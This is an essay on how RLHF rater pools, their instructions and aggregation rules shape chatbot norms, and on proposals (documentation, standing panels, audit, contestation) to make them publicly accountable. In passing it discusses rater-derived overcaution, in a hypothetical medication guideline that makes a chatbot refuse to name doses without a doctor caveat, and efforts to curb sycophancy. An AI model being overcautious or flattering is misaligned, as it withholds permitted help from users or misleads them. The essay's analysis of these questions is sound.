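# Proposals for making AI annotator pools accountable to the public

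## How paid raters shape what AI models value

A chatbot such as ChatGPT starts as a language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. At that stage it will continue abusive or false text as readily as any other. To turn it into an assistant, companies pay raters to judge its answers, then train it to produce more of what the raters preferred. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters are also called annotators, labelers or data workers, and a rater pool is everyone whose judgments are used for one dataset or model.

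Some of the raters' judgments concern quality, such as whether the answer did the task. Others concern values, such as whether the model should have helped at all, whether a joke demeans someone, or how bluntly to tell a user that he is wrong. A model may refuse a request or soften a criticism partly because of what a few dozen or a few thousand raters picked, and what the company told them to pick. Such a pattern is a rater-derived norm. These norms affect the public, but the public did not choose the raters and usually cannot learn who they are, what instructions they had, or how the company combined their ratings.

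### One rating from start to finish

Suppose a user tells a model, "My landlord is keeping my deposit. Write him a message that scares him into paying." The model produces two answers. Answer A is a menacing text message, while Answer B declines to threaten anyone and offers a firm letter that mentions small claims court. A rater sees the prompt and both answers and has to choose between them.

The rater also has rating instructions, which are the written guidelines, examples and corrections that explain how to judge. These instructions alone can determine which answer the rater picks. While collecting training data for InstructGPT, a model it built in 2022 before ChatGPT, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). For the final evaluation, it told them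 to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks, unless one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the stakes were low. A rater following the training instructions would probably pick A, but the same rater following the evaluation instructions a few months later would probably pick B.

The developer next uses an aggregation rule to turn many ratings into one training signal. If five raters saw the pair and three chose A, the developer could record a win for A, record 60%, or give some raters more weight. It could also drop raters who do badly on gold labels, which are answers the developer fixed in advance to test whether a rater judges as it would. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds that technical reports often justify such choices only partly or not at all.

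The ratings then train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity small:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the rater preferred, $y_l$ the other answer and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so applying it to the difference in scores gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first answer. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0, it predicts an 88% chance that the rater prefers A. The loss is then about 0.13 if the rater chose A and 2.13 if the rater chose B, and the larger loss leads to a larger correction. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and the loss is averaged over those pairs.

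In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them in place of human raters, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. Ouyang and colleagues collected human rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

The final stage of training can greatly amplify a small majority among raters. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, a reward model that has learned this exactly will score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The final stage rewards high scores and penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. For InstructGPT, this penalty had a weight of 0.02. At the exact optimum (leaving out an extra term that some versions used), the odds of A over B rise by a factor of $e^{0.41/0.02}$, which is several hundred million. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so this figure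 is an upper limit rather than a prediction. Even so, 40% support among raters does not mean the model will produce B 40% of the time.

### InstructGPT's forty raters

Few developers have described their raters as fully as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, which is old by the standards of the field. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies training data. The researchers kept the group small so they could work closely with it, and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

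OpenAI screened candidates on four criteria. Two measured how often they agreed with OpenAI's researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, each with a soft cutoff of 75%. For the third, candidates wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of 7, with a soft cutoff of 6. For the fourth, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because, for legal reasons, it could not hire by demographic group. The screening therefore tilted the pool towards people who judged as the researchers did, before rating began. That suits a pool meant to extend the designers' judgment, a role Coyne distinguishes from supplying independent evidence and from holding authority.

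Of the 19 raters who answered a voluntary, anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and almost 90% had a university degree. The survey gives only a rough picture, because each respondent accounts for about five percentage points and roughly half the pool did not answer. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), surveyed 21 raters and found them more likely to be white and American. It also argued that when people might disagree about what a model should do, the raters should include members of the groups the model will affect.

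Any two of InstructGPT's raters gave the same judgment about 73% of the time, but to save money Ouyang and colleagues had only one rater judge most comparisons. A different rater from the same pool would therefore have chosen differently in roughly a quarter of the comparisons, and the data doesn't show where. The reward model averaged over the judgments of whichever rater happened to get each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues concede that this average may be the wrong target, and suggest that for text that heavily affects a minority group, raters from that group might deserve more weight.

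The InstructGPT paper has some evidence that the choice of raters matters less than one might fear. OpenAI hired a second set of raters who had no screening and produced no training data. This second set preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The researchers also split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the missing group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on.

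The agreement between the two groups of raters is weak evidence on questions of value. Both groups came from the same two vendors, and the prompts were mostly everyday writing tasks. Only about 1% of the prompts in the reward model's training set asked for a moral judgment, and about 8% asked for opinionated content. If two groups from one labour market agree on which story about a frog is better, we still learn little about how a wider public would judge a model's refusal.

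The paper attributes the model's preferences to the raters, the researchers who wrote the instructions, and the customers whose prompts made up the dataset. It does not claim that any of these groups is the right source.

### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, describes one OpenAI rater pool in detail, based on a leak of instruction guides, Slack channels, real user prompts and the rating system itself. Hundreds of OpenAI contractors read what people type into ChatGPT. A rater picks a task from a dashboard, reads a real prompt, which can include a whole conversation, and summarises what the user wanted, then rates and critiques a set of candidate answers. The dashboard leaves out the username but sometimes shows a summary of the user's earlier chats, which can reveal where the person lives. The style set out in one guide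 is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

Two second-hand accounts of the investigation describe the raters' work. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, raters score each answer from one to seven. A firm called Crossing Hurdles recruits some of them, the AI-training company Mercor handles payment, and one contractor said the rate was more than $50 an hour. The raters' job is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less given to flattery and easy agreement), more restrained in tone and more sparing with emojis. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* gives the example that ChatGPT may say it found some information but may not talk as though it had worked as a chef. Raters do not check facts beyond obvious mistakes.

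How much an AI model flatters people and whether it may speak as if it had a life of its own are questions of value. Whoever writes the guide helps decide them for a service with more than 900 million users.

A contractor told 404 Media that the guidelines change often and have at times contradicted one another. Both accounts repeat this, but they appear to rely on the same contractor, so the rest of the pool may not have had the same experience. Such changes are ordinary. InstructGPT's instructions also changed as the researchers fixed confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure. But scores of five given in June and August may follow different rules, and without dated copies of the guide, nobody can tell whether a score reflects the rater's taste or the company's. The IBTimes Australia account also leaves unclear what OpenAI does with the scores.

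Other pools are far larger. Some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to a document mentioned in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which again relays 404 Media's reporting. Researchers can't talk through edge cases in a chat room with that many people as they can with 40. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

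### Where models do the rating

A developer can also use a model instead of human raters to compare answers, which is called AI feedback. The developer writes a set of principles, asks a model which of two answers fits them better, and trains the reward model on that choice as if a person had made it. In Constitutional AI, a version Anthropic described in 2022, a model judged harmlessness, the more value-laden criterion, while human raters still judged helpfulness.

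Outsiders can't easily tell how far the replacement of human raters has gone since. As of 2026, Coyne still calls RLHF the dominant method for aligning language models with human preferences. He notes that a popular alternative, direct preference optimization, drops the reward model but can learn from the same kind of human judgments. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, from January 2026, reports that Mercor took on more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Not all of these contractors are raters (one spent part of her time captioning video), so the figure is evidence of demand for human input but doesn't measure what share of ratings people still supply.

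AI companies are changing what they ask people to do. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, explains the change by contrasting software with other work. A computer can check whether code runs, so a model can learn by trial and error. No such test exists for an advertisement or a financial analysis, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write strict, detailed criteria for good work.

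The report follows a writer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who lost her content marketing work to AI. She came to Mercor through a Crossing Hurdles advertisement and joined several hundred people who wrote sample prompts, ideal answers and long lists of criteria that an ideal answer must meet. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client". Mercor paused the project two days after she started and later cancelled it. In her next assignment, she rated a chatbot's real conversations with users on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right.

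People are still part of the process, at least where the judgment depends on tone, warmth or what counts as good professional work. Written criteria may even give each person involved more influence, since a single list can affect the scoring of far more answers than a single rating does. When AI feedback replaces human ratings, the public's questions change from who chose A over B, and on what instructions, to who wrote the principles and whether anyone checks how the model applies them.

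### What accountability would require

Ouyang and colleagues remarked in 2022 that it is difficult to design an alignment process with "suitable accountability mechanisms". In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, Bovens complains that accountability can mean almost anything good, and he proposes a narrower meaning. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgment. It must also be possible for the actor to face consequences. These can be informal, such as damage to a reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament acts on it.

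Neither transparency alone nor participation meets the definition of accountability, though people often mistake them for it. Publishing information does not oblige anyone to scrutinise it. Consulting people provides input before a decision, but accountability requires a review of what the actor did.

Inside a rater pool, every part of the relationship exists, and it runs downward. The rater is the actor and the company the forum. Project Lily's raters write critiques to go with their scores. Reviewers question the work, the company judges it, and consequences follow, up to removal for using AI to do the rating. Turn the relationship round, so that the company is the actor and the public or some body on its behalf is the forum, and most of the parts disappear:

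- The actor is hard to pin down from outside. A developer writes the guide, one firm recruits, another pays, and a worker like Katya may not know whose model she is training.
- No forum has the job of reviewing how a company selects, instructs and combines its raters.
- An account appears when a company feels like giving one. The InstructGPT paper was a good account, but OpenAI published it voluntarily and addressed it to nobody with the power to respond.
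- Outsiders can ask questions, and the company can decline to answer. The raters who could answer are often not allowed to speak to the press.
- Judgment and consequences have little to work with, since a person who objects to a refusal cannot trace it to a rating or an instruction.

404 Media's investigation comes closest to being an exception. Bovens allows that a journalist can be a forum, and 404 Media asked questions and published a judgment of sorts. According to IBTimes Australia, OpenAI did not directly answer whether it had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, and after publication it pointed to a page on its website that mentions human review. This made OpenAI somewhat answerable, but it depended on a leak and concerned users' privacy much more than the norms the raters were teaching.

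Four proposals aim to make rater pools more accountable to the public. Documentation would require developers to publish a description of their raters as a group and the instructions those raters were given. Standing panels would replace part of the anonymous pool with raters who serve fixed terms, and either the panel's composition or its members' names would be public. External audit would let an independent body examine the ratings and the rule used to combine them. Contestation would let people formally challenge a norm that was derived from ratings and affects them. They would receive a decision with reasons, and a remedy if the challenge succeeds.

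## Who should answer for a rater's judgment

A tenant whose chatbot refuses to write a threatening letter to his landlord might complain to the company that makes it, and the company might reply that its raters preferred a polite letter. If the raters were a sample of the public with the power to decide, the tenant has at least learned who made the decision, but if the company hired them to apply its own policy, the company still has to answer for it.

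Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, describes three roles for raters, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. Raters in the extension role apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. A good rater in this role guesses what the designers would have said, and the designers have no reason to defer to her if they think she guessed wrong.

Raters in the evidence role tell designers something they did not know. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether its members find a word offensive. Designers who ignore this evidence are acting irrationally.

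In the authority role, a rating counts because of who gave it. A group that represents the public settles a question that reasonable people disagree on, and the designers have a reason to comply even if they still think the group is wrong. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature". He thinks a single rater doesn't have this standing, but a group can acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the company consents to its authority.

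Coyne works out how a company should build its rater pool for each role:

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Gold labels, or agreement between raters | One verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement between raters | Usually one verdict |
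| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever rule is fair, perhaps majority vote |

In the landlord example, three of five raters chose the menacing message. If they were extending the company's judgment, a designer who prefers the letter can record a win for the letter. If they were evidence of what the public thinks, the developer should record 60% for the menacing message, because it wanted to measure the split. If they had authority, the menacing message wins, at least under majority rule. Coyne notes that people on the losing side have more reason to accept majority rule when they vote on many issues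 and can expect to win some of them.

The argument for following a majority on questions of fact comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If raters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more reliable than any one of them. Five raters who are each right 70% of the time will produce a correct majority about 84% of the time. The calculation fails if the raters all learned the same mistake from the same instructions.

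Coyne puts InstructGPT in the extension role, and its researchers more or less said so themselves when they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In a 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic's researchers instead mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They chose raters for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned a few for very poor work, but did not filter them by agreement. Coyne puts this approach in the evidence role, partly because the researchers hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd".

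Coyne also classes DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, from the same year, as evidence. DeepMind asked raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice, which looks like an objective matter. But DeepMind chose the rules, so one could equally say the raters were applying company policy. His examples of authority are research proposals for weighting groups of raters, including one called jury learning, rather than accounts of how a company trained a commercial chatbot.

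He bases these classifications mainly on how researchers described and justified their choices. That shows the role the researchers intended for raters, but the raters may have understood their job differently.

### Why extension and authority don't mix

A company might want raters who speak for the public and also reliably agree with the company. Coyne calls this combination "flatly inconsistent". Any authority raters have comes from representing the public independently of what the designers want. Selecting them for agreement, training them on worked examples and overruling them when they deviate all take that independence away.

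Suppose a company picks 1,000 people by lottery, of whom 600 think the chatbot should write the menacing message and 400 favour the letter. The company then tests everyone on gold labels that favour the letter, and removes 400 of the 600 for failing. Everyone in the final pool came from the lottery, but support for the menacing message has fallen from 60% to one third, or 200 of the remaining 600 people.

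*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) draws on earlier studies of data work in which raters faced heavy workloads and strict quality requirements, and sometimes worked unpaid overtime to meet them. Under that pressure, raters tend to put what they think the client wants ahead of their own views. So even without any formal test, a company could hire a very diverse pool and still get back something close to its own opinion.

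The other combinations are more workable. Extension and evidence usually conflict, because raters can't follow both the designers' view and an independent standard when the two differ. But they are compatible if the designers want raters to track the facts or what the community thinks. Evidence and authority can also be compatible. Coyne borrows a comparison from the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that we have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

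Coyne calls it self-defeat when parts of a pipeline work against each other. He finds a mild case in the Anthropic project, where the researchers wanted raters' own judgments but discussed hard cases with them on Slack. Vague instructions cause a related problem, which he calls fragmentation. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and could reasonably have wondered whose idea of harmless to use. If some follow company policy and others follow their conscience, the reward model learns a mixture that nobody intended. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters often disagree, though he has no experimental evidence for it.

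### When a company says the public decided

The most serious failure for accountability is what Coyne calls misattribution, where the public description of a pipeline doesn't match how it works. A company might announce that thousands of ordinary people decided how its model handles politics, when in fact the company wrote the instructions, set the gold labels and removed the raters whose answers didn't match them. Responsibility then seems to move to the raters while the company keeps control.

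Coyne connects this with "agency laundering", a term from *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019). Their example is a department chair who wants to abolish a subject without making its supporters angry with her. She appoints a committee of people who she knows also want to abolish it. When the supporters complain, she tells them that the committee made the decision.

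In their definition, someone launders her agency when five things are true:

1. She is morally responsible for some matter.
2. She gives another person or process a part in causing the outcome.
3. She implies that this person or process has some morally relevant quality, such as neutrality.
4. This hides how much of the outcome she caused herself.
5. As a result, she fails to account properly for what she was responsible for.

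All five could apply to the company with the political announcement. The company is responsible for its model and gives raters a part in shaping it. It implies that the raters were free to disagree, which hides the effect of the instructions and gold labels. A user who asks why the model refused his request is then told about the raters instead of the instruction that produced the refusal.

Delegation can also be honest. In a second version of the story, the chair again expects the committee to abolish the subject, because a majority of any full committee would oppose it. But she appoints the committee because she believes the department should be governed democratically. Rubel and colleagues say she has laundered nothing, since she has to account only for setting up the committee. A company could likewise expect its raters to agree with it and still delegate honestly. If it had committed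 in advance to accept an answer it didn't like, that would be good evidence of honesty.

Rubel and colleagues also apply their definition of laundering to Uber. The company reminded drivers of their earnings goals to keep them driving, which they don't count as laundering because Uber openly explained why it did so. Uber also told drivers when to expect higher fares, which brought out more drivers and made the higher fares less likely. Its co-founder Travis Kalanick said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Rubel and colleagues count this as laundering because Uber had designed the pricing system. Saying "the raters preferred it" can be laundering in the same way.

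By this standard, the InstructGPT paper comes out well. The raters were unrepresentative and followed OpenAI's instructions, but the researchers said so.

### Could a paid rater represent the public?

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains. Authorization is how a representative gets the position, for example by winning an election. Accountability is the ability of constituents to punish the representative or get a response from her. Descriptive representation means that she resembles her constituents in background, interests or experiences. Pitkin also discussed whether constituents accept the representative and whether she serves their interests.

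A company authorizes a paid rater through a contract, and she answers to that company's reviewers. The public can't accept or reject her, because it doesn't know who she is. She may well serve the public's interests when she picks the better answer, but only as far as her instructions let her. A large pool can also represent the public by resembling it, which a single rater mostly can't do. But if a company replaces a skewed pool with a representative one, the public gains no more control over the pool.

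In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell makes a similar argument about OpenAI's 2023 call for experiments in democratic input to AI. OpenAI wanted representative groups to discuss questions such as how a model should present disputed views, and said the results would not be binding for now. Farrell points out that the public has not delegated anything to such a group, and that the group doesn't report back and may dissolve before anyone can object to its conclusions. He quotes Pitkin's remark that descriptive representation "entails neither authorization nor accountability". OpenAI was open about the experiment's limits, so this was consultation, but it would become laundering if OpenAI later said that the public had decided.

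Coyne is more optimistic about random selection. He cites philosophers who would choose lawmakers by lottery, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists lotteries as a possible form of authorization. But a lottery for lawmakers would presumably rest on a constitution or a law. Coyne concedes that only the designers have consented to the raters' authority. He replies that an organisation can create a body with power over itself, as governments do with independent agencies. The comparison is limited because a company could abolish its panel as soon as it became expensive. A panel with real authority would need a contract or a law that the company can't cancel on its own.

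A panel chosen by lottery would also need some way to answer to the public without elections. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes accountability as explaining oneself from accountability as facing punishment. Where representatives already share their constituents' aims, she thinks it more efficient to choose them carefully and have them explain their reasons than to rely on monitoring and punishment. This approach would suit the panel, since its members never stand for re-election. But explanation satisfies only part of Bovens's definition of accountability, which also requires that consequences be possible, so the panel would need at least a way to remove members for misconduct.

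### Which proposal fits which role

Coyne doesn't say how the public should hold anyone accountable for ratings. The matches below are inferred from his three roles, and he might not accept them.

If raters extend the company's judgment, the company should explain the norm they apply. The most useful documents are then the rating instructions, corrections and gold labels, because they contain the judgment the raters copied. The raters' ages and nationalities matter less. Coyne says that complaints about unrepresentative raters are misplaced when raters have this role, since a pool meant to imitate the designers will probably resemble them. Someone who objects to a refusal should be able to challenge the instruction behind it.

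If raters provide evidence about facts, the documentation should show what qualified them to judge. An external auditor can check a sample of ratings against independent sources, and a user can contest a norm by showing that it is based on a mistake.

Evidence about a community's views works more like an opinion poll. The public needs to know how the company chose its sample and worded the question. An auditor could put the same question to a new sample, then check that the aggregation rule hadn't erased a minority's views. A user would have grounds for complaint if they could show that the company misread the community, but not if they merely disagreed with the community.

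A panel with authority should be a standing body, with public rules for choosing its members and a written statement of which decisions bind the company. It should give reasons for its decisions. The company should answer for the questions it put to the panel and for whether it trained the model as the panel decided. An auditor could check the training.

One company may need all of these approaches, and Coyne recommends separate pipelines for different kinds of question. He would let the company choose the chatbot's tone, and treat raters' judgments as evidence of whether song lyrics are offensive or a medication dose is correct. He would give raters authority over political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but he thinks a decision to refuse still needs democratic input.

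Somebody also has to decide how much each pipeline counts. In the landlord example, the menacing message does what the user asked and the letter is less harmful, so the relative weight of helpfulness and harmlessness could determine which one is preferred before any rater sees them. Coyne says this choice raises the same question of extension, evidence or authority. A company should answer for the choice until it hands that choice to someone else.

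### Should the developer answer alone?

Coyne gives a good argument for keeping all responsibility with the developer. When raters serve as an extension of the developer, the developer has no one else to blame. When they serve as evidence or as an authority, the developer has a reason not to interfere with them, and this spreads responsibility. If it spreads far enough, there might be nobody to answer for a harmful norm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias used in 2004 about machine-learning systems whose behaviour nobody controls well enough to be responsible for it.

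Rubel and colleagues don't rule out real responsibility gaps, but they warn that claiming one can be a way to launder agency. They imagine a company that sells a toy robot that learns as it operates, without fully testing whether it could knock over a small child. If the robot injures a child and the company says that machine learning is unpredictable, the company is distracting from its own decision to sell the toy. The same goes for a company that says 10,000 raters produced a norm and no one chose it. The company still hired and instructed the raters, combined their ratings and released the model.

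The developer should always have to answer, but not necessarily alone. A panel with authority could explain why it chose a norm, while the developer explained why it set up the panel and how it carried out the decision. The developer should also pay for any harm, since a panel of citizens would have neither the money nor control of the product. But if only the developer's judgment counts, a few designers decide contested questions for everyone, which Coyne says risks elitism and paternalism.

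### Can we fairly hold raters to account?

According to Rubel and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if their role includes looking after the matter, they helped cause the outcome, and they had the capacity to be responsible, which includes access to the relevant information. Most raters fail at least the last condition, because they don't know how the company will combine their ratings, and some don't even know which company it is. Each rater also has only a tiny effect on the final norm. Better pay doesn't change this, since a well-paid rater still follows the guide.

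It would be unfair to blame individual raters for a norm derived from their judgments. Documentation, audit and contestation don't require this, since all three can be directed at the company. But members of a standing panel would accept a public role, know what their decisions do and be free to disagree with the company, so it seems fair to ask them for reasons, at least as a group.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, recommend paying people who take part in democratic control over AI. They say this would make participation no more exploitative than other paid work. Payment may not be enough to make participants independent, though. The raters whom Peter and Devlin describe were also paid, and they deferred to the client. A panel member whose fee or next term depends on the company has the same reason to defer.

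### The case against democratizing AI

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) objects to involving more people in more decisions about AI. He thinks the call for participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, leads to new injustices by taking resources, is morally short-sighted, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

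Himmelreich accepts that something needs democratic legitimation if it has a pervasive impact on people's lives, but argues that AI never has such an impact by itself, because it is always part of some institution. Wielinga and Buijsman reply, in part, that social media and search engines have their impact only because of their algorithms. One could say the same of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but the argument is much stronger for a norm about medical or political answers than for one about emojis.

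Their main argument for participation draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea that people live under domination when others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no say in return. On this view, people should have a voice that decision-makers take seriously, even if their input wouldn't improve the AI or change the final decision.

Wielinga and Buijsman support this with a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Explaining how the algorithm worked didn't make people think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Perhaps people valued having a say, or, as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, they may have discovered that the original result was already the best available. If having a say is what matters, publishing rating instructions won't satisfy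 people who can't challenge them.

Himmelreich's point about resources is harder to answer. He says the most marginalised people lack the time, money and social connections to take part, which "taints the democratic process". Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, but admit that some people still won't be able to take part and will need someone to represent their interests in another way.

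Other recent work also gives democratization qualified support. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions but allow that democratization may have drawbacks. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that democratic methods have a purpose when it is uncertain what is right, because a political process can justify a choice that theory can't. They doubt that these methods can fully prevent illegitimate coercion, and favour combining expert judgment with public participation and safeguards against monopoly.

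Himmelreich's objections apply most strongly to standing panels, which need members of the public to spend time on them and may attract those with time to spare. They apply much less to audit and contestation, which a regulator or a court could run, and strengthening such institutions is close to what he recommends. His complaint about duplication would apply only if some institution already reviewed how companies select and instruct raters and combine their ratings. A regulator doing that review would first need the rating instructions and the gold labels, because without them it couldn't tell whether the raters had judged for themselves or copied the company's judgments.

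## Documenting raters and their instructions

A regulator who wanted to see a company's rating instructions could start from an existing form. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several for describing the people who labelled a dataset and the conditions they worked under. They designed these mostly for shared datasets, so a company that trains a chatbot on private ratings would need to adapt the forms.

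### What goes on the forms

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, propose that anyone who publishes a language dataset should also publish a "data statement" describing it. For raters, the statement would list age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. They want the same details about whoever wrote the rating instructions. These details matter most when raters apply the writers' judgment, since the writers' backgrounds may then explain the ratings better than the raters' backgrounds do.

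One of Bender and Friedman's example data statements describes a set of labels for about 19,000 tweets, collected to study hate speech. It gives the ages, genders, ethnicities, native languages and income levels of 16 expert raters, whom the study's researchers recruited for their knowledge of feminism. Another 1,065 raters came from a crowdsourcing site, and Bender and Friedman could find out only their countries of residence. They acknowledge this in the statement, so readers know what information is missing.

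The first version of the data statement had no field for instructions or pay. In *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major (2021) added links to both, along with measures of how often raters agreed. They also want a new version of the statement for each new version of the dataset. Dated versions would help when rater guides change as often as Project Lily's reportedly did. They want companies to publish the statement whenever possible, even if the dataset stays private.

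*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed datasheets for any kind of data, from photographs to film reviews. Their seven sections follow a dataset from the reason for making it to its maintenance. One question is who collected the data and how much they were paid. A version for machine translation, *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), drops this question and all the questions about labelling. Outside experts were expected to fill in the forms, and they rarely have this information. Similarly, only the developer can fill in the most useful fields for a rater pool.

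The most detailed form for raters is CrowdWorkSheets, by Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022). It has 25 questions in five stages:

- **Task formulation.** Which parts of the task are subjective? What does the developer assume about the raters? How did it choose and test the wording, and what precise instructions did it give? What risks did the task pose, and did raters know about them beforehand?
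- **Selecting raters.** Which perspectives did the developer seek out, and which did it screen out as harmful? Did it select people by demographic group? What are the pool's overall statistics, and could background have affected the ratings? Does the pool include the communities that a model trained on the data may affect?
- **Platform.** Which platform did the developer use, why, and did it supply the raters the developer wanted? How could raters communicate with the developer, and did this change the ratings? How much did they earn, and by what standard did the developer set their pay?
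- **Analysis.** How did the developer define and check quality? Did it look for patterns in disagreement and for their sources? How do individual ratings relate to the final labels?
- **Release.** Could the ratings go out of date, and will the developer update them? Would a change in some definition make them less useful? Will the developer control how others use the data? Did it tell raters how it would release their work, and will it tell them about changes? Can they withdraw their ratings?

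Developers might disclose their gold labels when answering the form's question about screening, though the form doesn't mention gold labels by name. Díaz and colleagues fill in the form for an imaginary project on toxic tweets, in which the developer picks several tweets that its team considers unambiguously toxic and rejects any rater who disagrees. This may be a sensible way to keep out members of hateful online communities, but the ratings then can't show what the public thinks of such tweets.

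*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) includes a disclosure list specific to RLHF. It covers how a company selected and trained its raters, how it picked the examples they judged, what kind of feedback they gave, and how it checked quality and agreement. It also covers the reward model, including how the company modelled disagreement. The reward model details are useful because two companies could give identical answers about their raters and still train different models. The list focuses more on risks from the finished system than on raters' working conditions.

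The other forms compare as follows:

| | Data statement, 2018 | Data statement, 2021 | Datasheet | CrowdWorkSheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater demographics | Yes, and those of the instruction writers | Yes, plus the number of raters | Only a general question about groups in the data | Overall statistics, and any use in selection |
| Exact instructions | No field | Link to the guidelines | Only a general question about procedures | Yes |
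| Pay | No field | Link to details | Yes | Yes, with any pay standard used |
| Disagreement | No field | Agreement scores | No dedicated question | Yes, including its sources |
| Withdrawal of data | No field | Only under ethical review and consent | A question about revoking consent | Yes |

### A form for 1,000 medication raters

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to handle questions such as "I forgot my blood pressure tablet yesterday. Should I take two today?" It hires people to mark answers as harmful or not harmful, and publishes this form, in which every detail is invented:

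| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raters | 1,000 people: 600 in the US, 250 in India and 150 in the Philippines. 560 are women, 40 are 65 or older, and 90 have trained as doctors, nurses or pharmacists. |
| Instructions | Version 3, dated 2 March: "Mark an answer harmful if following it could hurt the reader. Always mark it harmful if it names a dose without advising the reader to ask a doctor or pharmacist." |
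| Screening | 1,250 people started. The developer removed 250 who matched fewer than 16 of 20 gold labels. |
| Pay | $15 an hour, but nothing for rejected work. |
| Aggregation | Five randomly assigned raters judged each of 20,000 answers, and the majority decided. |
| Disagreement | All five agreed on 70% of answers. |
| Withdrawal | Raters can withdraw their ratings until training starts. |

If the chatbot won't name a dose without mentioning a doctor, the second sentence of the instructions is probably why. An outsider who reads the instructions and finds this overcautious can object to that specific sentence. The raters' nationalities are mostly irrelevant here, since raters who followed the rule had no discretion about it.

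The outsider can also work out how much medical knowledge went into the ratings. Of the raters, 9% have medical training. If the developer assigned raters at random, the chance that none of the five judging an answer had such training is $0.91^5$, or 62%, and the chance that a majority had it is about one in 160. The developer could still truthfully announce that doctors, nurses and pharmacists helped to train its chatbot.

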